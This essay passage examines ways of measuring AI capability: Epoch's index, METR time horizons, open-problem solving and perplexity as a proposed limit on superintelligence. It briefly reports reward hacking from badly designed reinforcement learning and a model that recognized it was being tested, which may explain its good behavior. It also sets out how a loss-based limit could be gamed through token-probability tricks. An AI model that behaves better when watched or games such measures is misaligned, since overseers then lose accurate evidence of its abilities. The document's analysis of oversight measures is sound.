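A lead of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one, and ratings can keep rising as long as someone keeps winning. This works for the weakest sense of "superhuman", but it is less clear what the size of the lead means. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the best chess programs would never lose to a person however many games they played, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

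The research group Epoch AI applies similar mathematics to AI models in general. Its Epoch Capabilities Index treats each benchmark as an opponent:

expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model scores 88% when C is two units above D, 50% when they are equal, and 27% when C is one unit below D. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

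According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 is not a third more capable than one that scores 120. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale.

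Even equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in ability. The distance between two models depends on the benchmarks and on the S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI uses by convention. Epoch found that the pace of progress on the index nearly doubled in April 2024. The essay on the y-axis suggests that part of this may come from a wave of new reasoning tests, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. It describes the evidence as far from conclusive, but the index alone cannot rule out this explanation.

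The index has no fixed maximum, but every benchmark in it stops at 100%, so it can keep rising only while people can write tests that the best models partly fail. It also has no number that marks human performance or the point where superhuman ability begins. Epoch could test people on the same benchmarks, but a single scale suits language models because they tend to be good and bad at the same things. People have a different pattern of strengths. Someone might beat every model at a visual puzzle and score close to zero on graduate chemistry, so the formula would fit that person badly.

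### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, uses human time as its scale. It records how long people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. The fitted curve is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^α]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 1, the model succeeds at a third of the tasks that are twice as long as its horizon.

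*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

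A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. It isn't superhuman in itself, because people can do all the tasks on the scale. One could instead compare it with the testers' own horizon, which is about 1.5 hours according to the essay on the y-axis. GPT-5 had already passed that in 2025. But the length of a task depends on who does it. METR's own engineers did some of the tasks, which came from maintaining METR's code, about ten times as fast as the testers. If METR had timed its engineers instead, such a task would have counted as one hour long rather than ten.

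A time horizon twice as long does not indicate twice the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Treating each added minute as an equal gain in ability is even less plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that one update would count as a bigger advance than the whole earlier history of AI.

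METR's measurements have also become less certain as models improve. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can add longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive, and the new set includes tasks whose human times are only estimates. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

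Work is hardest to measure when nobody can check it automatically. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on their coding and optimization tasks. But two of METR's other tests required judgment, asking models to design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

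Measurements on ordinary work also give shorter horizons. OpenAI reported in November that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed about 46% without help. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's 27 hours for the best public models. Naam uses similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do on messy real projects. The two figures are for different models and tasks, but a ninefold gap is hard to explain by those differences alone.

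A scale based on human time doesn't work for tasks that no person has done. The essay on the y-axis gives the example of the time horizon an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. No number would be sensible, because most physicists would not have discovered it in any amount of time.

### Solving what nobody has solved

A machine that solves an open problem in mathematics has done something that everyone who tried has so far failed to do, so the comparison needs no timed human baseline. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proposed proof.

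Solving one problem that no human has solved does not make a machine superhuman. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s after mathematicians had failed for more than 350 years, and nobody concluded that he was more intelligent than the rest of humanity combined. When thousands of people work on hard problems, some of them will succeed where everyone before them failed.

The number and variety of solutions are better evidence. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how one model began to resolve long-standing questions one after another. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025. If AI produced most of these solutions, it has recently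 been better at solving famous problems than all the world's mathematicians together, and so is superhuman in the strongest sense at this one kind of work.

The systems, however, learned from centuries of human mathematics, and people posed the problems and often chose which ones to try. Companies seldom report how many attempts failed. Solving problems is also only part of mathematics, which includes deciding which questions are worth asking. Anyone can check a proof, which makes it clean evidence but also makes mathematics unusually easy to train on. A developer can let a model try millions of problems and reward the correct answers. That is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

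None of the formal definitions measures this achievement well. Proving a famous theorem has almost no weight in universal intelligence, and a measure restricted to tasks that people can do excludes it.

### Perplexity and compression

Pachocki proposes a measure that needs neither human baselines nor new tests, namely how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then measure its predictions on text it has not seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its loss and perplexity are

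loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigned the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is then 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

Better prediction also means better compression. Suppose one computer sends a text to another, and both run the same model. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 ideally takes one bit to send, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Arithmetic coding brings the total for a long text to within about two bits of the sum of these ideal lengths. As with gzip, the compressed size plus the length of the program that unpacks it, here including the model, is an upper limit on the text's Kolmogorov complexity. The loss doesn't include the model's length,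 so a model that had memorized the text would predict it perfectly with no penalty for its size, which is one reason to use unseen text.

OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing the mathematical results about 0.76. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the compressed code 23% smaller, which seems like a modest gain given the difference between an early chatbot and a system that solves famous problems.

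Part of the reason may be that some of the code, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a name, is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Pachocki says nobody knows how low the loss on real data can go. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.30, but 59% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring large gains in intelligence, so equal drops in loss don't mean equal gains in ability either.

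### The proposed limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed using this measure to set evolving limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommend using it alongside other evaluations, but give no number for any limit. Pachocki, whose essay of November 22 had suggested common limits, expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but can't predict what they will be.

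Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and carry out tasks. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures Kaplan uses. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

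| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's code) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

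Pretraining loss has this weakness because it measures only the predictor, while AIXI combines a predictor with a planner that chooses actions. Pachocki concedes the point and says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should by changing the last phase of pretraining or training partly for a different objective. The finished product might be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a bad figure would do the company almost no harm. But a company that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test.

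*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. In a subtler version, a model with a loss of 0.76 is changed to give one token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Each of those tokens adds about 230 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.23, to the same loss as GPT-3.5. An auditor who looked at individual tokens would catch this at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect that it will be unclear whether some changes count as cheating.

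Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior.

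Companies can't yet compare their models' losses, because they test on different text and may divide it into tokens differently. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but these figures don't show that Fable predicts three times as well. An agreed set of test texts and a common unit, such as bits per character, would fix most of this.

### What would a human score be?

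Limiting how far AI may exceed people requires a human score to compare it with, and neither Altman and Brockman nor Pachocki gives one. Unlike IQ, which is scored relative to other people, the perplexity OpenAI reports only compares models with other models.

Measuring a person's perplexity is possible but awkward. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess English text letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that each letter contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. To calculate a loss directly, a person would have to give a probability for every token that might come next, and recent models choose from about 200,000. People also tend to rule things out completely, and giving zero probability to a token that does come next makes the loss infinite, as with the letter Z.

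In a 2022 comparison by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, people predicted the next token worse than even small language models did. By this measure, AI was already superhuman when it could do very few people's jobs. People almost never practice predicting the next token, and they can understand a page well without being able to say how likely each word was.

The three senses of "superhuman" would also give different human scores, so the thresholds could differ widely. On OpenAI's code, the engineer who wrote a file would predict it much better than a novelist would, and the whole engineering team might do better still by pooling its guesses. None of these thresholds would measure how far a model with a loss of 0.70 exceeds people at science, persuasion or anything else that matters for keeping control of it.

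Loss is an unreliable indirect measure of whether a finished model matches people at a chosen set of tasks. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but very different abilities, so one model can be below the human standard while another with the same loss is above it. The relationship between loss and ability is also changing. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about four to ten times as fast as before since early 2026, while capability scores have not sped up nearly as much.

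A limit on perplexity could still slow AI development even without a human score to compare against. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor a model's behavior, and a company can agree not to go below a certain loss until it can monitor its models. Larsen and colleagues support such a limit despite its flaws because they think it would give people more time and companies could improve the standard later. To slow development, the limit only has to fall somewhere between the loss of today's models and that of stronger ones.
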